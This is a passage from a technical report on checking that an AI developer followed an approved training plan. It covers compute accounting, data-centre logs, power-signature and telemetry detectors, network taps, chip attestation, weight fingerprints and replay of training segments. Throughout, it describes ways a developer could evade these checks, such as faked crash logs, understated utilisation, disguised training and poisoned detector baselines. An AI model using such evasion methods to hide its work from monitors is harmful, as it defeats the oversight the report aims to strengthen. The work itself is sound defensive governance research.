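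Rollouts also make the hardware estimate less reliable. A model generates text one token at a time, and Zhao and colleagues explain that chips doing this spend much of their time waiting for memory. Assuming 40% utilisation during rollouts would therefore overstate the computation, and the error grows as developers do more reinforcement learning.

For merged models, the Commission counts the training of all the weights that went into the merger. The Forum says the same about separately trained models that a developer combines and then trains further. For Olmo 3, the total would include both midtraining runs that the team merged. At each stage of Llama 3's post-training, Meta also averaged models from experiments that used different data and settings. The weights from those experiments are part of the final model, so a developer should not be able to exclude those experiments as discarded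 branches.

### How large a deviation the totals can reveal

At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 chips in the example plan do about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so pretraining takes about 43 days. The table below shows how long the same cluster would need for various undeclared additions, and how large each is compared with the plan's total of 2.88 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Undeclared addition | FLOP | Time on the whole cluster | Share of the total |
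|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuning run | 10<sup>22</sup> | 26 minutes | 0.03% |
| 1 trillion extra pretraining tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 days | 4% |
| Twice the approved reinforcement learning | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.6 days | 17% |
| A second model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11 days | 22% |

With 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the developer could fine-tune the 200-billion-weight model on about 8 billion tokens, more than enough to change how it behaves. This cluster could supply the chip-hours used for each of Olmo 3's fine-tuning candidates in about 34 minutes.

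Ordinary variation in the hardware can hide a run of that size. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. The example cluster does about 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per day, and 2% of that is slightly more than the whole fine-tuning run. Measuring the chips from outside does not help much. *FLOP around and find out* describes an estimate based mainly on the chips' power use, which had a median error of 10.4% on small, ordinary workloads.

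A developer could also make room for a larger project by understating its utilisation. If it achieved 40% but declared 36%, pretraining would appear to take almost 48 days instead of 43. The cluster would have nearly five free days, enough for about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or more than 250 fine-tuning runs of the size in the table. The declared 36% would not look odd, since it is well within Epoch AI's typical range.

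The verifier can narrow this gap by measuring utilisation directly. It runs the developer's code for a few dozen steps on the same type and number of chips, times each step, and divides the computation per step by what the chips could have done in that time at peak speed. A test on far fewer chips would be less useful, because communication between chips takes up more time as the cluster grows. Published benchmarks help show whether the result is plausible, such as Nvidia's measurements of 42.8–45.1% for Llama 3.1 405B on clusters of different sizes.

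A verifier could probably bring the two estimates within 5–10% of each other using measured utilisation, an exact token count and a log of lost time. Comparing them should then reveal a second large model or twice the approved amount of reinforcement learning. The comparison might not reveal an extra trillion tokens, although the log of the data order should if the developer has not altered it. It would not reveal the fine-tuning run even if the margin were 0.05%.

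Some deviations from the plan do not change the total computation. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens takes exactly as much computation as the approved run, though the verifier could tell from a single checkpoint that the model is half the approved size. If the developer replaces a trillion tokens of approved text with a trillion tokens of virology papers, the number of weights, tokens and chip-hours stays the same. Every hardware estimate in this section also depends on a complete list of chips and hours, which the verifier has to confirm from the data centre's own records.

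## Records from the data centre: schedulers, networks and power

Data-centre operators keep records for ordinary reasons, such as finding faults and paying bills. A verifier can use these records to check how many chips the developer used, for how long, and whether the chips were busy when the developer says they were. The retention periods below are common defaults and habits, not legal requirements.

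| Record | Contents | Who controls it | How long it usually lasts | What it supports in the example plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | Each job's start, end, chips and outcome | Cluster operator | Indefinitely in Slurm, a common scheduler, unless the operator sets a limit | Number of chips, chip-hours, abandoned work |
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use, clock speed | Cluster operator | 15 days by default in Prometheus, a common monitoring program | Chips were busy or idle as logged |
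| Storage log | Time, name and size of each checkpoint | Cluster operator | Until somebody deletes it | Model size, unbroken training |
| Network traffic | Data moving between chips and in or out of the building | Cluster operator | Rarely kept, except as summaries | No outside data, no extra chips |
| Power readings | Electricity used by a chip, rack or site | Operator inside the site, utility at its edge | Years, for the utility's bills | Idle and failed time |
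| Cloud invoice | Type of chip and hours rented | Cloud provider | Years, for tax and accounting | Number of chips, chip-hours |

Telemetry may no longer exist six months after training, so the plan has to set its own retention periods. Each record also has limits. A scheduler log shows that a job ran on certain chips, but engineers choose the job's name, so it may not describe the job accurately. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard telemetry is the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip can therefore show 100% while doing little arithmetic, which makes this figure unsuitable for the hardware formula.

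Checkpoint sizes are more revealing because they depend on the number of weights in the model. Weights and optimizer state typically take about 14 bytes per weight, so each full checkpoint of the example model would be about 2.8 terabytes. Regular writes of about 1 terabyte would suggest that somebody was also training a model with 70 billion weights. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints for later checks would take about 100 hard drives, which would cost about €50,000 before backups at the drive price given in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

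### What a real log looks like

Meta's paper on Llama 3 sorts the 466 stops in its 54-day log by cause. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to settings or datasets. Faulty chips caused 148 of the 419 unexpected stops, failures in the chips' memory caused 72 and software bugs caused 54.

From these figures, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example plan's 43 days of pretraining would have more than 300 failures. A log with only 20 would look edited, and one with 2,000 would need an explanation. Planned stops are more useful for checking the run against the plan, because a stop to change the dataset should match an amendment to the plan.

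Useful training time was above 90%, so each stop took up at most about 17 minutes on average. A developer could hide the 26-minute fine-tuning run described in the previous section by inventing one crash, slightly longer than average, among several hundred real ones.

Power readings can expose a made-up crash in a training log. When one chip fails in a large training job, the others wait, and power use drops. Meta described swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre when all its chips paused or restarted together. If the log shows a 26-minute crash but the meter shows the cluster near full power throughout, the log is wrong. This check requires readings every few minutes from a meter that the developer cannot alter.

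### Compute accounting

Compute accounting combines these records into a balance:

total capacity = declared work + failed time + idle time + unexplained time.

Suppose the developer in the example plan has its cluster for 60 days. With illustrative figures for failed and idle time, the balance might look like this:

| Entry | Days of the whole cluster |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.6 |
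| Logged failures and restarts | 4 |
| Logged idle time and maintenance | 2 |
| Unexplained | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **60** |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such a registry should show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A remainder of 2.4 days would be small enough if the rule banned only new frontier models, but too large for checking the example plan, because the cluster could process another trillion tokens in that time.

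The balance also depends on how the verifier converts declared work into chip time. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. In one of their methods, the verifier assumes that the developer ran its declared work very efficiently, so the developer gains nothing by understating its utilisation. But this can make an honest developer look guilty. If the verifier assumes 45% utilisation and the developer achieved 40%, the declared pretraining accounts for only 38 of the 43 days. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

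Another of their methods estimates the chips' total operations from power use. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. The verifier also has to limit how much recomputation the developer can claim. With full recomputation, the example model's pretraining would take 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a developer that claimed full recomputation but did none could hide 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than the budget for reinforcement learning.

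Developers can also overstate the computation they declare. Baker and colleagues describe a developer that claims to have run the same job more often than it did, submits code containing useless calculations that it never runs, or declares inference (using a trained model to produce answers) whose answers it can predict with little compute. Checking for near-identical jobs would catch the repeats, and requiring the developer to reproduce intermediate results would make it harder to pass off predicted answers as real inference. Useless calculations are the hardest to catch because the verifier has to find them in the code.

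Some jobs on AI chips, such as physics simulations, have nothing to do with AI. They use chip-hours but produce no model. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such jobs to other types of chip or re-running parts of them from saved states. If a job isn't sensitive, the verifier can inspect it instead. Inspection should be easier in domestic oversight than under a treaty, since the verifier and the developer are under the same law.

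### Telling training from other work

Power readings can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In a large training run, power draw rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, whereas inference has no such regular cycle.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to make 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip's power draw as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. They found that the optimizer's update to the weights was especially easy to recognise. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used chips' standard telemetry instead of a probe. Their data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads.

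Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method in which the verifier records the chip's supply current during permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and later flags anything that looks different. The method needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated power readings for the whole facility, where a meter is easier to install and protect than on the chip.

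| Study | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detection for the hardest disguise; at least 98% with a second test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% for the hardest disguises |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged | At least 99.9% for five disguises |
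| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute observations, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

The disguise that was hardest to detect in the first two studies was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. This is a serious weakness for checking a plan, because small fine-tuning runs are also hard to detect from FLOP totals. The facility-level simulation tests only whether the meter can detect a large run, because it includes several small training and fine-tuning jobs as background even when the main job is inference.

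Hiding a large run could take much more computation, though. In that study, the only disguise that evaded the detector made the amount of work vary greatly from step to step. In small training experiments, runs disguised this way needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same loss.

These methods were also designed to detect training where there should be none, but an approved run is itself training. The classifier will correctly label the run "training" even if the developer uses a forbidden dataset. The methods are more useful on chips that the developer says are idle or serving customers. A verifier could perhaps adapt Kimpson's method by recording the approved training and flagging departures from it, but he tested it only with inference and idling as the permitted work.

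False alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, monitors on all 16,384 chips in the example would raise about 45,000 a day. The verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, which would make a small hidden job harder to find.

The developer could also spoil the reference recordings. The monitor sets its alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to these, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether, without raising more false alarms. The verifier therefore has to control what the chips run while it makes the recordings.

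### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues explain that this would mean modifying proprietary hardware that carries about a terabyte per second. Links between servers are easier to tap and carry about 100 gigabytes per second. At that speed, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether a cluster ran only the declared code.

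Cankaya and colleagues avoid the internal links and put a device at the boundary between the data centre and the outside world. Its job is to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves:

1. The device overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries none either.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
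3. The developer stores the contents. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the verifier's checks can run without revealing the data.

The design works without a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The developer can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.

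The device exists only as a design. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at a data centre's edge carries 100 gigabits per second. Similar components already work at high speed elsewhere, including at stock exchanges. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That sum is less than 1% of such a data centre's cost, and better compression and packaging could reduce the sum greatly.

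The main way data could leak is through the model's answers, because rounding differences between the original calculation and a repeat leave room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design assumes that no other channel carries data out of the building.

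Incoming traffic may be more useful than outgoing traffic for checking a training plan. Hashes of everything that entered the cluster could help show whether the developer brought in data outside the approved dataset. They would not reveal forbidden data already in the building, or synthetic data that the cluster generated. A developer could also train an undeclared model and use it on the same site without sending it through the device.

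### A wider proposal and its critics

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a larger scheme around such taps. Cankaya argues that totals such as training FLOP reveal too little about compliance, so the records should identify every use of a model. The taps would record everything as hashes, and the verifier would later check random samples by repeating the calculations. To make exact repeats possible, the developer would log the chip type, weights, software versions, how it split the work across chips, and how many inputs it processed together.

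The scheme suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained group, so the verifier needs to tap only the links in and out. A training run may spread across the whole cluster, so the verifier would have to treat the cluster as one unit or sample its very fast internal links. Keeping full traffic records is demanding even for ordinary networks. Cankaya notes that US government guidance once called for federal civilian agencies with the most advanced logging to keep such records for 72 hours, but the government rescinded that guidance in May 2026.

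In the comments on the online version of *A System Overview*, one reader objected that exact repeatability would burden every workload, including harmless ones. The framework, mathematical libraries, communication software and data pipeline would all have to behave identically each time, and any update could change that behaviour. The reader expected developers to respond by moving serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that inference software is usually repeatable under fixed conditions and that DeepSeek V4's inference code is fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

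The objection is weaker for domestic checks of a training plan. The verifier can set numerical limits, as Su and colleagues do, instead of demanding an exact match. A developer also couldn't avoid the burden by moving an approved run to other hardware, because the plan specifies the cluster and the move would be a deviation. But making a large training run repeatable would still burden the developer, even if the verifier checked only a few segments.

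Readers also worried that false alarms would lead the verifier to ignore real ones. Cankaya acknowledges in the draft that a mismatch does not show whether somebody cheated or a component failed, and leaves open the procedure for deciding between them. In a reply, Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

### Records held by other companies

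If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records, which the developer can't edit. Chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, so the provider has a commercial reason to count them. An invoice for a reserved cluster usually covers every hour, busy or not, so it is good evidence of total capacity but weak evidence of what ran. A verifier should therefore ask the provider for its raw usage records as well as the invoice. Some providers, however, have a stake in the developer's success. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

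An electricity utility is more independent but sees less. The 16,384 H100 chips in the example can draw about 11.5 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. A 26-minute fine-tuning run at full power would use about 5 megawatt-hours, or 0.04% of what the chips use in pretraining, which is too little to notice in a monthly bill. But utilities often record large customers' use every 15 minutes, and those readings could show that a supposedly idle cluster was working.

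Checking is harder when the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then controls every record made inside it. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier install its own meters on the power supply to each server or group of servers, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. One sensor per chip would be most precise but could require millions of devices across the industry, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

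*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A domestic regulator with the right to enter could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the plan and copy the logs during training, before the developer has a reason to edit them. These checks would not reveal chips in a building the developer never mentioned. When a commenter raised this problem, Cankaya agreed it was important but treated it as outside the draft's scope. A domestic verifier could look for such chips in chip suppliers' sales records and cloud providers' customer records.

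## Chips that log and sign what they ran

Most of the records kept in a data centre come from software that its operator controls. Chips can provide stronger evidence by signing reports about themselves with a key that the operator cannot read. Such a signed report is an attestation, and producing one takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
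2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. It refuses to run firmware without a valid signature.
3. The chip's security hardware hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. The developer therefore cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
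5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip already has the main parts: built-in keys, a checked start-up and signed reports.

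The manufacturer can supply the expected values for its own firmware and drivers, but not for the developer's training code. An approved plan would need to include a hash of that code, and a reviewer would have to read the code before approving it. After any later change, such as Hugging Face's replacement of SmolLM3's dataloader, the code would not match the approved hash until the reviewer approved an amendment.

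An attestation proves that a particular chip had loaded particular software when it signed the report, but not what the software did afterward. For example, a training program can read the approved dataset or a folder of virology papers, and its measurement will be the same in both cases.

A verifier can narrow this gap by approving a program that hashes its input files and puts the hashes in the signed report. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe one such system, AICert, which links the settings, the dataset's hashes and the final weights in one hardware-backed proof. It supports only fine-tuning, and only with a fixed software package. Large runs are harder to check because developers often split a model across many chips, only some of which handle the input text. O'Gara and colleagues list checking the dataset in such a system as an open research question.

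Attestation also gives no information about chips that never report, so the verifier needs a complete list of the chips in the cluster and a report from each one for the whole period.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Shavit's 2023 proposal adds evidence about the training. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the developer's storage, and hashes the copy. The random timing prevents the developer from swapping in harmless weights just before a copy. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

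Later, an inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. The weights depend on the data, settings and random seeds, so a transcript that lists the wrong data should fail when the verifier repeats part of the training. But Shavit leaves open how to build a test that no fabricated transcript could pass.

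The number of fingerprints a run leaves depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. In Shavit's calculations, each chip saves one about every ten days. If the developer in the example plan secretly trained a second model with 70 billion weights, the training would occupy the cluster for 11 days. Each chip would have a 67% chance of saving at least one fingerprint of that model, so an inspector who checked three chips would find such a fingerprint about 96% of the time.

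The 26-minute fine-tuning run would leave about 30 fingerprints across 16,384 chips. To have a 90% chance of finding one, the inspector would need to check about 1,275 chips. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so this could take one person a year or more. Over 60 days, the checked chips would also store about 7,600 fingerprints, and the verifier would have to test the developer's explanation for each one. Sending the hashes to a central server would avoid many of the visits, but the verifier would still have to do this testing.

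Shavit's own figures show the same pattern for much larger stocks of chips. Shavit assumes H100s running at full speed and a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of the run | Inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
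| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Saving fingerprints more often would help catch small runs, but it would slow down training. Even if each chip saved one only every ten days, the example cluster would save one about every 53 seconds. If each fingerprint paused the whole run for one second, training would slow by about 2%.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs store in different parts of memory, and it cannot easily distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips until better methods exist, so any guarantee would cover only the remaining chips. These exemptions are less of a problem when checking an approved plan, because the plan specifies the cluster and the reviewer can require the firmware on every chip in it.

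### What present chips offer

Nobody sells chips with Shavit's firmware. The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, which encrypts data and weights while a chip is using them and provides attestations that the protection is on. Customers usually use it to rent machines without trusting the cloud provider.

Confidential computing can now cover work spread across several GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran inference and training on eight Nvidia B200 chips in one server, with the protection on and then off. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet do this, but that statement came from a report published a year earlier and was already out of date.

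| Work on B200 chips | Extra time or lost speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on 4 or 8 chips, well configured | About 1.5–3% |
| Training a dense model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | 11% |
| Training the dense model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Almost all of the extra training time came from encrypting the data that the chips exchange. The arithmetic was hardly affected. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only the performance overhead and assumed that the security worked.

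If the protection adds 13% to the run time, pretraining in the example plan would take about 48.6 days instead of 43, and utilisation would fall from 40% to about 35%. A verifier who had measured utilisation with the protection off would find more than five unexplained days in the compute accounting. The short speed test on the developer's code therefore has to use the same protection setting as the real run.

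The slowdown could be much worse on a large cluster. The example plan's 16,384 chips would fill 2,048 eight-chip servers, and the benchmark covers only one. With protection on, the B200's network cards cannot write straight into GPU memory. Data moving between servers has to pass through both servers' main processors, over an encrypted link that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour. The protection also disables some tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak protected data.

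In its technical description of the newer Vera Rubin platform, Nvidia says the protection extends to a whole rack, covering 72 GPUs, their main processors and the links between them. Grace, the previous generation's main processor, did not support confidential computing. Attestation covers the chips, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload, and can work without an internet connection. Nvidia's product page lists the rack as in full production.

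Nvidia promises "near-native performance" but gives no figure for training. The rack supports a standard for connecting devices securely to the protected environment. Asad and Grunseid expect this standard to make the detour unnecessary if both the GPUs and the network cards use it. But 16,384 of these GPUs would fill 228 racks, and Nvidia describes a protected environment that covers one rack, so a verifier would still have to combine the racks' reports and check that nothing outside the list took part in the run.

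### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Current chips can attest to their software but were not designed to check compliance with training rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It would monitor the data and instructions going in and out, check them against a set of rules, and sign the result. A secure enclosure around both processors would reveal tampering or respond to it, for example by erasing the secret keys.

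Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their results. For example, they could sign a claim that a model took less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or any details of the method. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a tamper-evident enclosure good enough for checking past training. Only promises about future use require an enclosure that can disable the chip. The technology is therefore easier to build for checking an approved plan than for enforcing a treaty.

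Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build this decade. They estimate that adding it to all leading chip designs could take one to four years, and that older chips could take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier training. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari quotes a similar estimate and says the technology still lacks a working prototype.

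Fitting extra parts to existing servers would be faster. Developers could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot or replace the network card with one that also does the guarantee processor's job. However, the B200's confidential computing blocks other devices from directly accessing its memory, so Nvidia might have to change that feature before a plug-in processor could read the weights. New firmware or software would be faster still, but it would depend on the security features the chips already have.

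Cost could be an obstacle too. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate 1–2% extra cost in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it. They think 20% might be acceptable with high-level political support. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 11–13% for 16-bit and mixture-of-experts training, which is well above 5%.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. The example cluster would have more than 300 failures during pretraining, and technicians cannot open an enclosure each time without leaving signs of tampering. Either the design has to allow maintenance or the cluster has to keep working with some of its chips out of service.

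### A small system that signs training records

The prototype platform AIBoMGen produces similar records without special chips. It runs training jobs and signs hashes of their data, settings and results, so anyone with the platform's public key can check whether a file has since changed.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested it on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training took 13 seconds or 231, which is about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. Larger files would take longer to hash. At one gigabyte per second, a single 2.8-terabyte checkpoint of the example model would take about 47 minutes, though several machines could share the work.

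The platform handles only classification and regression, on tables and images, using one software library, TensorFlow. It cannot train a language model. It also accepts any dataset in a valid format, including one deliberately filled with misleading examples.

The scheme depends on trusting whoever runs the platform, because the platform signs all records with one key. A frontier developer that ran it on its own cluster would be vouching for itself. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. They also suggest adding confidential computing later, which could let users run more of their own code and still get trustworthy records.

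### Trusting the hardware

The owner of a chip can take it apart, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted hardware. Shavit accepts that signed reports alone may not stop a well-resourced developer, so the proposal includes physical inspections. Most physical attacks would damage the chip in ways an inspector could see, especially if the chip had tamper-evident packaging.

Whether this is enough depends on the opponent. In *Beyond Training*, which covers models in use, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and considers none adequate against a state-level operator. A company under domestic law has fewer resources than a state, and its managers could face criminal penalties if an inspector found a tampered chip. Many of its employees would also be in a position to report the tampering.

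The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia installs the keys, supplies the expected values and sells chips to the developers it would be vouching for. If someone stole its signing keys, or if it made a secret exception for a large customer, false reports would look genuine. Shavit proposes using open designs for the security hardware, which outsiders can examine. By 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one called Caliptra. The factory might not follow an open design, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests taking some finished components apart to check them against it. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose avoids this problem, but it monitors only the traffic at the edge of the data centre.

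Ansari notes that the owner may have to replace a chip if the signature scheme fixed in its hardware becomes unsafe. Valsorda has warned about 256-bit elliptic curves, so a reviewer should ask which scheme the chips use.

Developers worry that the checks could expose their methods. Most of these schemes give the verifier hashes instead of the data itself. In Shavit's version, the developer later supplies the real data and weights inside a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and the verifier learns only whether the checks passed. This approach protects the training code less well, because the reviewer or an auditor has to read the code to know what an approved hash stands for.

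Slow replacement of old chips is a bigger obstacle to enforcing a treaty than to checking a single plan. A treaty has to cover nearly all powerful chips, whereas a reviewer can refuse to approve a run unless the cluster supports attestation. Developers already have chips that support it, but they could still train something else on older chips that sign nothing.

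## Re-running parts of the training

Replay tests a training record without any special chips. The verifier repeats part of the training from a saved checkpoint and sees whether it arrives at the next one. The procedure has six steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments. It also keeps the data order, settings and random seeds.
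2. The developer hashes the checkpoints and lodges the Merkle root.
3. The verifier picks segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and the data, and the verifier confirms that both match the lodged hashes.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint on machines it trusts, trains on the same data in the same order, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint.
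6. Using only hashes, the verifier confirms that each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, and that the last checkpoint is the finished model.

The last step is easy to overlook. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay scheme for scientific research and points out that, without this step, someone could submit segments from one run and the model from another.

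Repeating a segment takes as much computation as the original training did. The table applies this to pretraining in the example plan, assuming the verifier has 1,024 H100 chips, a sixteenth as many as the developer, and also achieves 40% utilisation. The last column assumes 1% of segments deviate from the plan.

| Segments checked | Share of pretraining repeated | Time on 1,024 chips | Checkpoint storage | Chance of catching the deviation |
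|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 34 days | 2.8 petabytes | 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 206 days | 2.8 petabytes | 97% |
| 50 of 10,000 | 0.5% | 3.4 days | 28 petabytes | 39% |
| 300 of 10,000 | 3% | 21 days | 28 petabytes | 95% |

Extra storage is much cheaper than extra replay. Keeping 10,000 checkpoints instead of 1,000 would add about €450,000 for hard drives, at the price used earlier. Repeating 3% of pretraining instead of 30% would save about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. To keep 10,000 checkpoints, the developer would have to write 2.8 terabytes every six minutes, or about 7.5 gigabytes per second.

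Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the verifier pick segments during training. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. If the developer in the example plan did this daily with 10,000 segments, it would hold about 650 terabytes at a time, plus the chosen segments. But nobody could check a deleted segment later, even if an employee reported something suspicious about it.

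The verifier also must not fix the total number of checks in advance. If the total were 300, a developer that had counted 300 checks would know that the verifier would not check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead selecting each segment independently, with the same probability.

### Proof-of-learning

The idea of using replay as evidence comes partly from work on model theft. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wanted to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, and to let a company check training that it had sent to untrusted machines.

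A proof-of-learning consists of four ordered lists that cover the training steps. The lists contain the weights at regular intervals, the positions of the training examples in the dataset, signatures of those examples, and other details such as the learning rate and optimizer.

The verifier first checks the initial weights, because a thief could otherwise claim that a stolen model's weights were randomly generated. A statistical test compares the initial weights with the random distribution that the trainer says it used. The test can detect even brief training. One model's weights failed it after an average of seven training steps, and another's failed after a single step. In the example plan, the verifier can skip this test and instead regenerate the initial weights from the lodged seed.

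Next, the verifier finds the segments in each pass through the data where the weights changed most. It repeats those segments and measures the distance between its weights and the trainer's. The proof fails if any distance is above a threshold. The threshold has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats, but smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data.

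Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, each trained for 78,000 steps. When they repeated a single step of the smaller one, the weights differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the difference was about 96% of that distance. Using the software's deterministic mode reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help with the larger model.

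Tiny differences build up over thousands of steps, so the verifier has to repeat short segments, each from its own checkpoint.

As Shavit notes, later researchers found that a trainer could pass the original check without training the model honestly. Newer designs generally require the trainer to submit its records before the checker picks segments at random, instead of picking those with the largest changes. They also make the re-run reproduce the original training exactly or replace the simple distance between weights with a stricter comparison.

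Nguyen and colleagues tested random selection on networks with up to about 500,000 weights, checking ten segments per run. They caught every trainer that had tampered with all of its steps. When trainers skipped the last 10% of training and fabricated the records, 31–49% of runs passed, compared with the 35% the sampling formula predicts. No run passed when the trainer had fabricated half of it.

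Statistical tests on the training logs could not replace re-running parts of the training. Given one made-up run and one honest run, the tests rated the made-up one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The complete scheme would be too expensive for a frontier model. The verifier also trains its own model for comparison, so checking takes 1.5–2.3 times as much computing as repeating the training. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

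### Why two honest runs differ

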